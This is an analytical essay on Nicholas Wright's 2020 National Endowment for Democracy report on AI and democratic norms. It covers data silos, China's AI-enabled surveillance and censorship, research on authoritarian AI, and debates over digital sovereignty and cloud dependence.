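# "Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Norms": Nicholas Wright's 2020 Report for the National Endowment for Democracy

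## The report, its author and the question it asks

*Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Norms* (2020) is a 14-page policy report by Nicholas D. Wright, a British neuroscientist who writes on technology and strategy. It examines what governments can do with personal data once artificial intelligence (AI) makes the data easy to analyse. Wright argues that China is using this ability to build a system of digital authoritarianism, in which digital technologies carry out key parts of repression and social control. He argues that other countries may copy this system unless democracies offer them something better. Wright was writing two years before chatbots such as ChatGPT reached the public, and he chiefly had in mind AI that recognises faces and speech and finds patterns in large collections of data.

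The International Forum for Democratic Studies, the research arm of the National Endowment for Democracy (NED) in Washington, published the report in August 2020. Lindsay Gorman, who studies emerging technology and democracy, and Rebecca MacKinnon, a writer on internet freedom, peer reviewed it. The Smith Richardson Foundation, an American grant-maker, helped pay for the project. According to a notice at the front, the views are Wright's own and not necessarily those of NED or its staff. The Forum announced the report in its *September 2020 Newsletter* as the fourth in the series Sharp Power and Democratic Resilience.

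Sharp power is NED's term for authoritarian influence abroad that impairs free expression, compromises independent institutions and distorts politics. *Testing the Limits* (2026) dates the Forum's first work on the idea to nearly ten years earlier. Wright cites a January 2020 article on it by Christopher Walker, Shanthi Kalathil and Jessica Ludwig, all of whom the Forum thanks in the report for their contributions at NED. Under NED's definition, a government that funds language courses abroad exercises sharp power only if it uses them to do damage, for example by getting a lecture cancelled. Applying the definition therefore depends heavily on who judges the damage, since NED itself funds political and civic groups in other countries, whose governments tend to call that interference too.

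### The publisher and its money

NED is legally a private nonprofit, but it is funded largely with public money. According to NED's *Freedom Is a Strategic Investment*, Congress authorised the funding in 1983, after President Ronald Reagan urged democracies to support free institutions abroad. By law, NED receives an annual grant through the State Department. It uses the money to fund groups in other countries and four institutes with ties to the two main American parties, business and organised labour. By NED's archived account, it set up the Forum in 1994 to connect research on democracy with this practical work. In December 2019, eight months before Wright's report, Congress raised the annual grant from $180 million to $300 million. The National Democratic Institute, one of the four institutes, welcomed the increase.

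The Trump administration began blocking NED's access to its funds in January 2025, and NED sued in March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Endowment for Democracy v. United States of America*. By August, The Washington Times (2025) reported, the government had withheld as much as $95 million of that year's $315 million, and Judge Dabney Friedrich ordered it to stop. Congress approved another $315 million in February 2026, after an attempt in the House to bar the funding failed by 291 votes to 127, according to USGLC's *Congress Reaches Agreement on FY26 International Affairs Spending*. The lawsuit was still open in late October 2026. Owen Kirby (2026), a former employee of one of the institutes, writes in *Whither the National Endowment for Democracy?* that the institutes increasingly depend on this single appropriation, while agreement in Congress about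 its value is declining.

The House Appropriations Committee's *From Reagan to Today* (2026) describes NED as "a critical tool to advance U.S. foreign policy priorities". At the hearing it summarises, NED's president, Damon Wilson, told members that China is NED's largest programme. He defended the growth of NED's budget partly by pointing to the advanced technology in the hands of authoritarian governments, which is Wright's subject. An organisation that asks for money on these grounds has an interest in reports that find a large threat. Wright had published the core of his claims two years earlier, so NED did not plant them, and its interest does not make them false. But the funding is a reason to check how much space the report gives to each government's surveillance.

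### How Wright came to the argument

Wright trained as a doctor at University College London, practised as a neurologist in Oxford and London, and took a doctorate in neuroscience. He then moved into strategy, working first on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and later as an adviser to governments. His speaker's biography in NSI's *COVID, Artificial Intelligence, and the Global Order* (2020) lists the Pentagon's Joint Staff, the Royal Navy and the German software company SAP among the bodies he advised. During the pandemic he went back to frontline medicine. His medical background shows in the report, where he treats disease monitoring as a normal case of surveillance and asks how to keep repression out of it.

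Wright first stated the thesis in *Foreign Affairs* in July 2018. He argued that AI offers governments a way to grow rich while repressing their people, although political theorists had long supposed that they had to choose between the two. Censors can block political talk selectively and let commercially useful information through. Software can also estimate who is likely to dissent, and an authoritarian state can feed it phone activity together with tax returns, medical records, bank statements and police files, which no Western company is allowed to combine. Wright expected people who know about the predictions to start behaving like model citizens and, drawing on psychology, he expected this behaviour to change their beliefs in time. He thought the system only had to look workable for other governments to try it, and he did not say that it would work in the long run. "You are exporting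 a system of control," he said in an interview for Axios' *Orwellian surveillance is changing us, and it's powered by AI*, distinguishing this from exporting an ideology such as communism.

Wright edited *Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order*, which the US Air Force's Air University Press published in 2019. He drew on it for the NED report's account of AI and its diagram of how different kinds of personal data combine to train an AI system.

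In April 2020 *Foreign Affairs* published Wright's *Coronavirus and the Future of Surveillance*, which compared five East Asian responses to the pandemic. South Korean officials traced possible carriers through card payments and camera footage. Taiwan gave every hospital, clinic and pharmacy access to patients' travel histories. Hong Kong put electronic wristbands on new arrivals, and Singapore made it illegal to refuse to cooperate. In China more than a million local monitors logged movements and took temperatures, and a colour on a phone app determined whether the phone's owner could pass a city checkpoint. Wright concluded that Western countries needed "democratic surveillance" of their own. He proposed a reserve of tens or hundreds of thousands of contact tracers who would be accountable under legislation and work within public health bodies, without the involvement of the police or security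 services. He also proposed keeping health data separate from card, camera and immigration records.

Wright counted Taiwan, a democracy, as a success, but it had succeeded partly by linking databases of the kind he wanted Western governments to keep separate. The essay does not resolve this conflict, although Wright objected only to "routinely" combining such data, which might permit it in an emergency.

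A good deal of the August report comes from these essays, in places almost word for word. Wright repeats the comparison of the pandemic with 11 September 2001, whose lasting effect on surveillance few people understood at the time, and the warning that digital authoritarian competitors "stand ready" to benefit from democracies' mistakes. The concern with technical standards goes back to 2018, as does the claim that merged personal data is what makes AI so useful to a repressive state. The framework is new. Wright organises the argument around affordance, turns his earlier advice about joined-up data into a general case for data silos, and tries to reclaim the phrase "digital sovereignty" from Beijing and Moscow. He also writes for different readers. In 2018 he told Western governments to break up the technology giants and prepare to push back against the "digital authoritarian heartland".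 Neither proposal appears in the NED report, which assigns most of the work to civil society.

In his April essay, Wright acknowledged that democratic governments had used wiretaps against political rivals and dissenters throughout the twentieth century. He named the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance and Total Information Awareness, a US project to find terrorist suspects by sifting vast amounts of personal data. In the August NED report, he keeps a general remark about the growth of surveillance after 2001 but also leaves out these cases. The omission suits the publisher, though lack of space would also explain it. Wright still asks for laws to prevent routine mass surveillance by a citizen's own state.

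### Affordances

Wright takes the term "affordance" from cognitive science, where it means a possibility for action that someone perceives in a tool or an environment. His example is that e-readers and tablets both display books, but a tablet also lets its owner film, browse and send messages, so the owner does things that would not occur to someone with an e-reader. A system that engineers build for one purpose will often make other actions possible, whether or not they intended it. Wright also cites a maxim from strategists that "capabilities create intentions", meaning that people come to want what they find they can do.

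Together these ideas mean that good motives are a poor safeguard. A health ministry may set up location tracking only to stop an epidemic, but ministers who inherit the system will see that they can use it to find out who went to a demonstration. Good Authority's *The coronavirus is expanding the surveillance state*, a commentary from the same period, makes a similar point, that central storage helps a government combine data and later reuse it for other purposes. It cites a US surveillance court's ruling that the FBI had unlawfully used communications data first collected for something else.

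The maxim is too strong as a general law. Governments never do many of the things they can do, and Wright himself offered an explanation in 2018, when he wrote that countries with strong traditions of individual liberty would probably take the new technology in one direction and countries without them in another. Congress defunded Total Information Awareness after the press and civil liberties groups objected, although some workarounds survived out of public view. On that account, institutions decide the outcome more than the technology does. The two positions are compatible if the report is mainly advice for countries with weak institutions, which is how Wright frames it. Where nobody can count on a court or parliament to block the misuse of data, it makes sense to want a system that makes misuse difficult.

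### The upside of surveillance

Wright uses "surveillance" to mean any systematic monitoring and data collection. He holds that the rich countries could not have made their social and economic progress without it, and he does not regard it as an evil to be minimized. He cites nineteenth-century Britain, where laws to protect factory workers, fight infectious disease and curb pollution and food adulteration all needed inspectors, so the state created or greatly enlarged inspectorates. Government, business and universities also gathered far more statistics than before. Over the same decades, Parliament became steadily more democratic.

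The April essay has the better details. The first inspectorate for child labour in factories had four men. In 1854, after cholera killed 127 people around a single Soho street in three days, the London doctor John Snow interviewed the victims' families. He traced the outbreak to a water pump and persuaded the local authorities to remove its handle.

This history is a counterexample to the claim that any growth in state monitoring must weaken democracy. It does not prove that monitoring helped democracy, or that another country can expect the same result. Wright claims only that a society can have the benefits of monitoring and keep its liberties.

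The example is harder to apply to AI. Factory inspectors watched employers on behalf of children; they visited premises and did not keep a file on every citizen. Snow relied on local contacts and had to persuade officials with evidence. Wright's broad usage puts these activities under the same label as a database of everybody's movements, but they have little else in common. Four men could not watch a nation, and the expense of inspectors and clerks must have restrained the Victorian state, as Parliament and the courts did. By Wright's account, AI makes surveillance cheaper and partly automatic, which removes that restraint. Britain was also becoming more democratic, while Hungary, Poland and Kenya, which he names as "wavering or backsliding", could be heading the other way. The example of the inspectors supports monitoring that has a narrow purpose and is overseen by a legislature, but it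 gives little reassurance about large general-purpose systems in fragile states. Wright seems to see this, because he puts the history next to the warning about affordances and draws his question from both.

### The question and the four parts

Wright asks how to establish "democratically accountable rules and norms" that yield as much as possible of the benefit of AI-supported surveillance "without creating technological affordances that could facilitate authoritarian concentrations of power". He addresses the question to civil society groups, above all in fragile democracies, that work on privacy, human rights, free expression, technological standards, public health or consumer protection. This choice follows from the series, which the Forum designed to produce ideas for non-governmental action, and it fits NED's work of funding such groups. But legislatures make the rules and ministries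 order the databases, and civil society groups can do neither. Wright replies that the public gets a meaningful say on the limits of these systems largely through consultation with such groups and through the groups' own action, though consultation requires a government willing to consult.

Wright answers in four parts. In part one, he describes how linking personal records strengthens digital authoritarianism. He recommends data silos, which are separate stores from which officials may share data only case by case and with permission. Part two is about digital sovereignty, and he wants civil society to work out democratic models that protect individuals from foreign powers and from their own state. Part three covers foreign influence in swing states, the countries that great powers compete to win over. He recommends that technologists and civil society groups jointly build tools that help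 citizens resist manipulation. Part four covers the competition within the international bodies that set norms and technical standards for AI. He urges civil society to press for openness in these bodies and to promote standards that protect privacy.

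## Joined-up data and the case for keeping it apart

Wright starts from the premise that AI is only as good as the data it trains on, and he distinguishes broad data from ground-truth data. Broad data is the information people generate in daily life on phones and digital platforms. Ground-truth data consists of high-quality records such as tax returns, medical records, bank statements and police files. Broad data is plentiful but hard to interpret, and ground-truth records can label it so that a system learns which patterns in phone data go with debt, illness or a criminal record. Governments hold most of these records or decide who may see them. China can therefore link the two kinds of data for each person, a process called data integration, while liberal democracies "cannot and should not". Wright concludes that the only way to deny a full digital surveillance state what it needs is to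 withhold integrated data.

An invented example shows what linking data makes possible. A shopkeeper's phone places her at a hospital on three evenings and in another town on a Sunday, and in the same month she stops posting on social media. Someone with only the phone data could explain her movements in many ways. But her son's medical record shows that he is having treatment, her tax return shows that the shop's income has halved, and a police file shows that her cousin organised a petition in the other town. An official who sees all of this may conclude, without any help from AI, that she is about to sign the petition. If the police also have files on 2,000 people who signed earlier petitions, engineers can match those names to phone records, train a model on what the records had in common in the weeks before people signed, and run it on millions of people who have no police file.

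The example also shows a weakness in the term "ground truth". Police files record whom the police noticed, which depends on where they looked, so a model trained on these files learns partly to predict police attention.

Wright's premises don't fully support his conclusion. Merged records may make AI much better at repression, but a state without them may still have enough data to use AI that way. Police need camera footage and photographs labelled with names to identify a face in a crowd, and in a country with identity cards a single office may hold those photographs. Links between tax, health and police records matter more for the harder task of predicting who will cause trouble.

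### Selective and predictive control

In 2020 Wright repeated his 2018 claim that AI lets a government censor selectively and predict who is likely to dissent. His early example of selective censorship is the Great Firewall, China's internet filter, which lets users reach some of the global internet and blocks the rest. Xu (2020) gives a political reason for wanting such predictions. Rulers who cannot tell who is discontented have to buy off the population broadly, which is expensive. Digital surveillance lets them replace some of that spending with preventive repression of particular people.

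The Great Firewall illustrates selectivity, but such a filter can work without a file on anybody. Xinjiang provides better evidence for integration. The authorities there have used a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to surveil and imprison the Uighur minority. Wright notes that it brings together diverse forms of data, and he cites leaked documents on the importance of "one person, one file". The passage, which his endnote reproduces, orders staff at the internment camps to keep a file on each inmate's ideological education, discipline and grades, and to update the police platform when inmates enter or leave. The rule therefore covers people already locked up, a narrower group than Wright's sentence implies, so the platform supports his case better than the slogan does.

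### How far China has joined its data

Wright is more careful about social credit, the set of Chinese schemes that record whether people and companies obey the law and keep their promises. He writes that attempts to integrate separate data under these schemes have had "varying degrees of success", and that many local experiments were meant to combine government and private records.

The success was modest. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from a German institute that studies China, describes a loose collection of programmes involving 47 institutions, with no single score for each citizen. The programmes mainly target companies, and for individuals the main concern is unpaid debt. Agencies keep blacklists for particular sectors, but for some of these lists only 10 to 25 per cent of the records effectively reach the central databases. The system relies heavily on human investigators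 and is the least digitised of China's monitoring projects. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* reports that only 19 of about 330 cities run schemes that collect data on behaviour and combine rewards with punishments. Social credit is a poor guide to what the police can do. MERICS points out that other systems handle political surveillance, and that the domestic security platforms have advanced much faster and under fewer limits.

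Chen and Greitens (2022), in *Information capacity and social order*, found that local Chinese governments are better able to defuse protest when they adopt platforms that connect "information islands", the separate data stores kept by different bureaucracies. This supports Wright's premise that connecting data gives governments something that collecting it alone does not. It also shows that integration takes work, even in a one-party state. In June 2025 China's premier signed regulations that require existing government data platforms to join one national system (Xinhua, *China unveils new regulations on government data sharing*, 2025), partly to break down "data silos", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *New Rules Advance Data-Based Governance System*. Five years after Wright's report, Beijing was still trying to achieve much of the data integration he feared.

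China's information islands owe much to rivalry between agencies and between central and local government. *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden University dissertation, describes how such rivalries shaped the social credit system. These gaps in data sharing were not designed as a safeguard for citizens, and they did not protect the Uighurs.

### What a frightened population teaches a machine

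Wright expects the data available to the Chinese regime to be "excellent for training AI". The political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace dispute this in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), and Farrell restates their reasons in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). He argues that officials whose careers depend on a number will doctor it, and that machine learning cannot fix this political problem. He also argues that biased systems do more damage where few people can openly criticise them. Farrell calls these plausibility claims and points to a younger colleague, Eddie Yang, for evidence.

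Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, argues that people under repression hide what they think, so the more a state represses, the less its AI can learn. Yang tested this on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, using a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. According to Yang's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression, and the drop was larger in crises, when people reveal what they had been hiding. Farrell reports that extra data from the censored service helped negligibly, while Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped significantly. But Nathan Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that imported posts do not make up for the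 bias, partly because people inside China use coded language that differs from speech on Western platforms.

Yang's result concerns what people say, and Wright can partly answer it with his distinction between the two kinds of data. People can be careful about what they post, but they cannot easily stop earning money, seeing doctors or carrying a phone to work. Fear should therefore distort records of these activities less than it distorts political talk. The same is not true of police files and local statistics, which officials write with their superiors in mind.

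Another problem with prediction is that even an accurate system can flag mostly innocent people when real threats are rare. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate in a population where one person in 10,000 is a real threat to the regime. Among a million people, the system finds 99 of the 100 threats but also flags 9,999 innocent people, which is 1 per cent of the other 999,900, so about 99 in every 100 flags are wrong. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can never remove the trade-off between enraging innocent people with a loose threshold and missing opponents with a tight one.

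The critics' arithmetic is right, but less reassuring than they suggest. Real opponents are nearly a hundred times as common on a list of 10,000 flagged names as in the whole population, and a state with plenty of police and few scruples can work through the list. For half the flags to be correct, the rate of false alarms would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,000. Merging records is one obvious way to try to lower it, so the critics' argument helps explain why a regime would want merged records.

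### Facial recognition and unrest

The best measured evidence on whether AI strengthens an autocracy is in *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government purchasing contracts for those awarded to facial-recognition firms. They found 28,023 such contracts from police and other public security bodies, including one for a system covering at least 30 million people.

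Unrest led the police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its purchases of police AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. When the economists counted only the unrest they could attribute to local weather, the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

It was harder to establish whether the purchases worked. The police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that tends to bring people onto the streets, and found that it produced less unrest where the police had already accumulated more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and the same increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither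 did AI that hospitals, schools and banks had bought. The police also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs.

The estimate of a quarter should be treated with caution because the stock of police AI, unlike the weather, is not random. The estimate also falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance in the simplest version of the model, although it meets that standard when the economists allow for population. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

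The study supports Wright's general claim that AI helps an authoritarian government keep control, but it gives much less support to his claim about data integration. The measured effect came from cameras and facial recognition software, and the study's design does not depend on anyone having joined tax returns to medical files. A country could keep every silo that Wright recommends and still give its police this capability.

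### After language models

In 2020 Wright judged that AI was good at perception, such as recognising faces, and at narrow decisions that plenty of data could describe. Its main weaknesses were that it could not assess context, so people had to make even common-sense judgements, and that it needed vast amounts of labelled data, which took a lot of work to produce. He expected technologies that used AI's existing strengths, including surveillance, to dominate the following five to ten years.

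Language models have largely overcome the two weaknesses. They learn mostly from unlabelled text and can take on a new task from a written instruction, so a censor who once needed thousands of labelled examples of a forbidden topic can now describe it in a paragraph. They also handle context well enough to explain a joke or detect an evasion.

In Wright's argument, ground-truth records mattered so much for training because they supplied labels. That reason is weaker when a model can read a woman's messages and infer that her son is ill. But the same ability makes merged records more useful to consult. Records in different formats, with free text and misspelt names, used to be tedious to combine, and a model can now read them together and summarise a person's life on request. The danger has shifted somewhat from training models to looking people up, and keeping records apart is at least as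 relevant to that. Wright's remedy may therefore still be useful, even though the technical reason he gave for it has weakened.

Newer work on China fits this picture, though much of it comes from organisations that campaign against the Chinese government. *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (Weber, 2025), written for the same NED forum that published Wright's report, describes "city brains" that combine data streams from across a city and may help the authorities stop protests before they start. Weber adds that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, so the state can access privately held data. Security services can feed this data in bulk into systems that sort people into categories, but leaders and their officials still make most of the decisions. *The Party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI with support from the Human Rights Foundation, reports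 that the Communist Party uses language models to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent in advance.

People are still involved in the process. As Law describes it, AI screens posts first and human reviewers decide the doubtful ones. In September 2025 a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about living to 150, and one WeChat user found that a private joke about immortality never reached the colleague it was meant for. Yet in 2022 the authorities were slow to deal with protesters who held up blank sheets of paper. Wright's observation that machines need human help with context was still partly true in 2026, but for a narrower range of cases.

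### The recommendation

Wright argues that democracies should keep data divided, as they do power. They deliberately split power among branches of government and accept slower decisions because a single centre of power makes tyranny easier. Managers generally regard data silos as a nuisance, a view Wright considers wrong, and dangerous for politics. As examples of this view, he cites three World Bank reports from 2016 to 2018 that advise governments to break silos down, a *Harvard Business Review* article that puts 80 per cent of the work of becoming "data-driven" into integration, and the software entrepreneur Thomas Siebel, for whom "a unified data stack is a prerequisite".

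The analogy is useful, but separate storage resembles the separation of powers only if the people who control access to the data are also independent. A court can refuse a president because judges have their own authority and security of tenure. Two ministries with separate databases usually answer to the same cabinet, and a data officer who refuses a request can lose the job.

Wright's second argument is about security. Chinese hackers stole intimate data on about 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, including government employees with security clearances. He argues that the damage would have been much smaller if the agency had stored the records separately. He compares it with the *Titanic*, which sank because its bulkheads were too low to keep the water in the breached compartments. The hack shows the danger of a very large store, but it is weaker evidence against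 linking departments, because vetting and personnel records were both part of this agency's own work. A single department can build up an enormous store without linking to any other. Splitting a store also creates more places to defend, some of them in offices with little security expertise.

The *Titanic* comparison fits a different problem better than the one Wright had in mind. The ship had compartments, but water spilled over the top of them. Similarly, databases that look separate can share an identity number, and anyone with permission to query both can join them in seconds without building a central store. According to MERICS, China had little trouble linking credit files to individuals through their identity numbers, and the hard part was getting agencies to share. Physical separation would not cover queries that join databases, but Wright's condition that sharing needs permission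 each time would, if somebody enforces it and keeps a log.

Wright also concedes that some sharing brings efficiencies, but he argues that nobody has explained why innovation would suffer if the tax service lacked unfettered access to medical and genetic records. He chose an easy example, and the case for sharing is stronger elsewhere. Researchers who want to know whether a drug causes heart attacks ten years later need prescriptions linked to hospital admissions for millions of people, and an office looking for benefit fraud needs income records. Case-by-case permission can accommodate both but causes delays, which Wright does not estimate.

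The report is weakest in answering the objection that a government can abolish the silos it has built. Wright calls for data-protection law, surveillance reform and watchful civil society groups, all of which help most where the government already respects limits. His advice on contact tracing is stronger because it would leave later governments with no records to link. He wants health authorities to keep the data apart and to delete it once they no longer need it, "despite the temptation to keep it".

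### Three tests

Singapore's contact-tracing programme, TraceTogether, came close to following that advice. Phones and small tokens recorded which other devices had been nearby, the record stayed on the device unless its owner tested positive, and old entries expired. The government had said that it would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could demand the data under the ordinary criminal procedure code, and they had already sought it in a murder case. The programme's design had kept the data apart, but this older and broader law still gave the police access. After a public outcry, parliament passed a law in February that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime. This repaired part of the damage, and legislation is roughly what Wright would have advised at the start.

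China's health codes failed more crudely. In 2022 people in Henan province who feared for their savings in several rural banks planned to travel and protest. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red, which barred them from travelling, as Anastasopoulos and Lian recount. The officials presumably had to match bank customers to health codes, so a real barrier between the two sets of records would have hindered them. They needed no clever AI, only a list of customers and the power to change their codes, and the people who held that power were the ones with a reason to misuse it. The case illustrates an affordance in Wright's sense. It also shows that silos offer little protection when one authority can order both sides to cooperate.

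The third test came in the United States, where President Donald Trump signed an executive order entitled *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* on 20 March 2025. The order directs agency heads to give designated federal officials full access to unclassified records, to share and consolidate data across agencies, and to seek data from state programmes that receive federal money. Its stated purpose is efficiency, which Wright's opponents in business and at the World Bank also wanted. Wright had written that liberal democracies "cannot" combine data as China does, but the obstacles in the United States were statutes and habits that a president could test.

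The courts gave mixed rulings. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, to use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In August a federal judge in California stopped immigration officers from using Medicaid health-insurance data from the states that had sued, then in December let them use basic details such as addresses, but not medical information. The tax service had agreed to help immigration officers find people and had given them tens of thousands of addresses. In November a judge in Washington found that this broke the law on the confidentiality of tax returns and blocked the policy. Congress had tightened that law in 1976, after Richard Nixon's White House tried to use tax records against its political enemies.

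## Digital sovereignty and technical standards

Data silos limit what a government can do with records it already holds. Companies hold much of the other data, often from abroad, and the second part of Wright's report is about who should have authority over them. He warns against telling fragile democracies that they can only have either a borderless internet "where anything goes" or a closed system of surveillance and censorship. The borderless model does not help a government that worries about foreign propaganda or untaxed platforms, so offering only these two options makes it easier to persuade that government to choose the closed one.

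Few democracies were at either extreme even in 2020. Rachel Hulvey and Beth Simmons, quoted in Lawfare, write that liberal democracies have "long departed to some extent from a vision of open digital borders". A July 2026 House of Lords Library briefing summarises an article by Samuele Fratini and colleagues that finds four models in use. Some governments regulate companies to strengthen citizens' rights, some leave more to the market, some reserve decisions for the state, and some build up national companies and send them abroad along with the country's technical standards.

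Wright wants democracies to take back the term "digital sovereignty" by redefining it as "the digital face of the broader principle of sovereignty", where sovereignty means supreme power within a state. China's government set out its own version, "cyber sovereignty", in a 2010 white paper. According to Lawfare, the idea in Russia and China means total control over the information environment, which the authorities present as necessary for social stability or regime survival.

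Wright makes the new definition of digital sovereignty democratic by adding the condition that the state must protect individuals, including from its own abuses. Without it, the definition does not separate democracies from authoritarian states, since Beijing also claims supreme power within its borders. A government can easily adopt the definition while ignoring the condition.

The term has also meant individuals' control over their own data. Kenneth Propp, in *Waving the Flag of Digital Sovereignty*, a 2019 post for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traces its early popularity to privacy manifestos that called for such control. Wright thinks individual control is not enough because, for example, it would do nothing about misinformation, and it leaves each person solely responsible for dealing with very large companies. He prefers data-protection law, on either the American or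 the European model, together with surveillance reform. He thinks people should be able to see their data in a form they understand and delete it easily, and companies should not share it by default.

### What the state has to do

Wright gives three examples of state functions that must extend to the digital world. Governments have to hold foreign technology companies accountable to elected legislatures and independent courts, for instance over child-abuse imagery or the handling of medical data. They have to defend their politics against authoritarian interference, using cybersecurity agencies that are subject to independent oversight. They also have to tax the digital economy, or they will lack the money for public services and emergency support like the aid they gave businesses and households during the pandemic.

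Only states can do these things, but many struggle to when a powerful government backs the companies. President Trump has threatened a 100 per cent import tariff on any country that imposes a digital services tax, according to the House of Lords Library. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans it accused of coercing American platforms to censor. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who reportedly played a key role in the EU's law on online platforms. If the EU faces this much pressure, a country like Kenya has even less room to act. In these cases another democracy is the obstacle to democratic control, a possibility Wright does not discuss.

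### The 92 per cent figure

To show that the location of data matters, Wright writes that the United States stores "some 92 percent of the Western world's data". He adds that democracies would obviously not let China or Russia store 92 percent of their cloud data. His source is Propp's Atlantic Council post, which gives the figure in a single sentence without saying who measured it or how. It appears that the figure can't be traced any further.

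Others have since repeated the number without adding any evidence for it. Amiot, Palencia and colleagues cite the same post in *European Digital Sovereignty*, a report by the consultancy Oliver Wyman. *Strengthening digital sovereignty makes Europe less vulnerable both politically and economically* (2022), from the Dutch research institute TNO, puts it at "more than 90 per cent". Marketing text for the French technology company Thales credits the World Economic Forum and applies the figure to servers that American companies own, which is a different claim.

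It is also unclear what the figure measures. If "the Western world" includes the United States, much of the 92 per cent is Americans' own data stored at home, which does not make anyone dependent on another country. "Data" could mean everything on every phone and office server, or only what is in the cloud, and Wright switches from one meaning to the other in consecutive sentences.

Figures for ownership and market share are easier to interpret. *Changing Landscape of European Cloud Computing*, from the French think tank Ifri, put the share of European data hosted by non-European providers at 80 per cent in 2021. American companies hold more than 70 per cent of the EU cloud market, according to Orrick's *Data Localization and the Sovereign Cloud* (2026). These figures support the claim that Europe depends heavily on American companies. They don't show that the data is in the United States,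 since American providers run large data centres in Europe. Wright's argument needs only the weaker claim about dependence, and the 92 per cent figure should be dropped.

Who owns a cloud provider can matter as much as where it stores data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a court can order a provider with an American presence to hand over data it stores abroad. In June 2025 the French Senate asked Microsoft France's legal director, under oath, to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. According to the House of Lords Library, the director answered no.

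Wright suggests that a state might allow cloud analysis of its citizens' more personal data only in countries that meet specific standards. EU law already worked roughly this way. Companies may send personal data abroad if the European Commission has judged the destination's protection adequate, or if they supply other safeguards such as standard contract clauses. In July 2020, a month before Wright's report, the EU's highest court struck down the Commission's decision on the United States because of American surveillance law.

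### From Chinese to American dependence

In 2020 Wright worried mainly about Chinese examples, such as the growth of China's cloud companies in Africa and South-East Asia, although he noted that France and Germany wanted to avoid relying on either China or the United States. By 2026 the argument in Europe was largely about the United States. *Digital sovereignty* (Burwell and Propp, 2026) describes how American pressure has sped up Europe's efforts to reduce its dependence.

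Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost access to a Microsoft email account in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions, and the case did much to change opinion. Microsoft maintains that it never suspended services to the court itself. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the court, also reportedly lost Google and Amazon accounts. In 2026 Washington temporarily placed export controls on two of Anthropic's most powerful AI models, which the House of Lords Library links to new doubts about Britain's reliance on foreign AI. These events show that American policy can cut off individuals and delay access to particular products, but they are weaker evidence that Washington would switch off a whole country's cloud services. The House of Lords Library quotes Matthias Bauer, of a Brussels think tank, as "highly sceptical" that the Trump administration would use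 a digital "kill-switch" against Europe or Britain.

European governments agree more on the problem of digital sovereignty than on how to solve it. The EU's cybersecurity agency drafted a certification scheme for cloud services in December 2020. Some member states want it to include a "sovereignty" requirement because of American laws on access to data, and EUISS (2025), the EU's security think tank, describes the dispute that followed. According to a later Atlantic Council article, people still disagree about whether sovereignty depends on where data is stored, whose law applies or who owns the supplier. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a Tech Sovereignty Package that includes zones in every member state where data centres could be built faster. SOMO, a Dutch campaign group, objects in *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* that the zones would mostly benefit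 American technology companies and investors.

### Objections to the concept

Wright admits that democratic talk of digital sovereignty has the "unhappy consequence" of seeming to validate China and Russia. Maurer (2014) had similarly warned that other governments could use European proposals, made after the 2013 revelations of foreign surveillance, to justify violating rights. Two events in 2021 illustrate the concern. Uganda shut down the internet on the eve of its January election, and its president cited Facebook's removal of pro-government accounts. Nigeria banned Twitter in June after the company deleted the president's tweets. Chander, in *Data sovereignty*, counts both as assertions of digital sovereignty. Both governments could also claim to be performing Wright's first function, holding a foreign company to account.

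They would probably have acted without a European term to borrow, so the term itself may do limited harm, but it is convenient for such governments. At a 2019 meeting, the internet governance scholar William Drake observed that invoking sovereignty trumps other political concerns (Digital Watch, *Digital sovereignty and internet fragmentation*, 2019). A civil society group in a fragile democracy may do better to campaign for particular rules, such as requiring a court order before any shutdown, than for "digital sovereignty", a term its government can also use.

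Storing data in its home country also makes it easier for that country's government to access. An activist may be safer keeping email on a foreign server, because the local police then need help from a foreign company or court. National control of data can therefore conflict with protecting people from their own government, and Wright says little about how to balance the two.

Chhimpa (2025), in *How National AI Clouds Undermine Democracy*, argues that national clouds concentrate power in opaque contracts between officials and companies. Microsoft and the local company Core42, for example, built and operate Abu Dhabi's cloud. The article is an opinion piece and documents no abuse of such a cloud. Agencies can also share a data centre without sharing their records. Chhimpa does identify useful safeguards: an independent board with power to audit systems and reject uses, a charter passed by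 the legislature, and contracts that let a government leave its supplier. Like Wright's silos, these safeguards depend on institutions that fragile democracies often lack.

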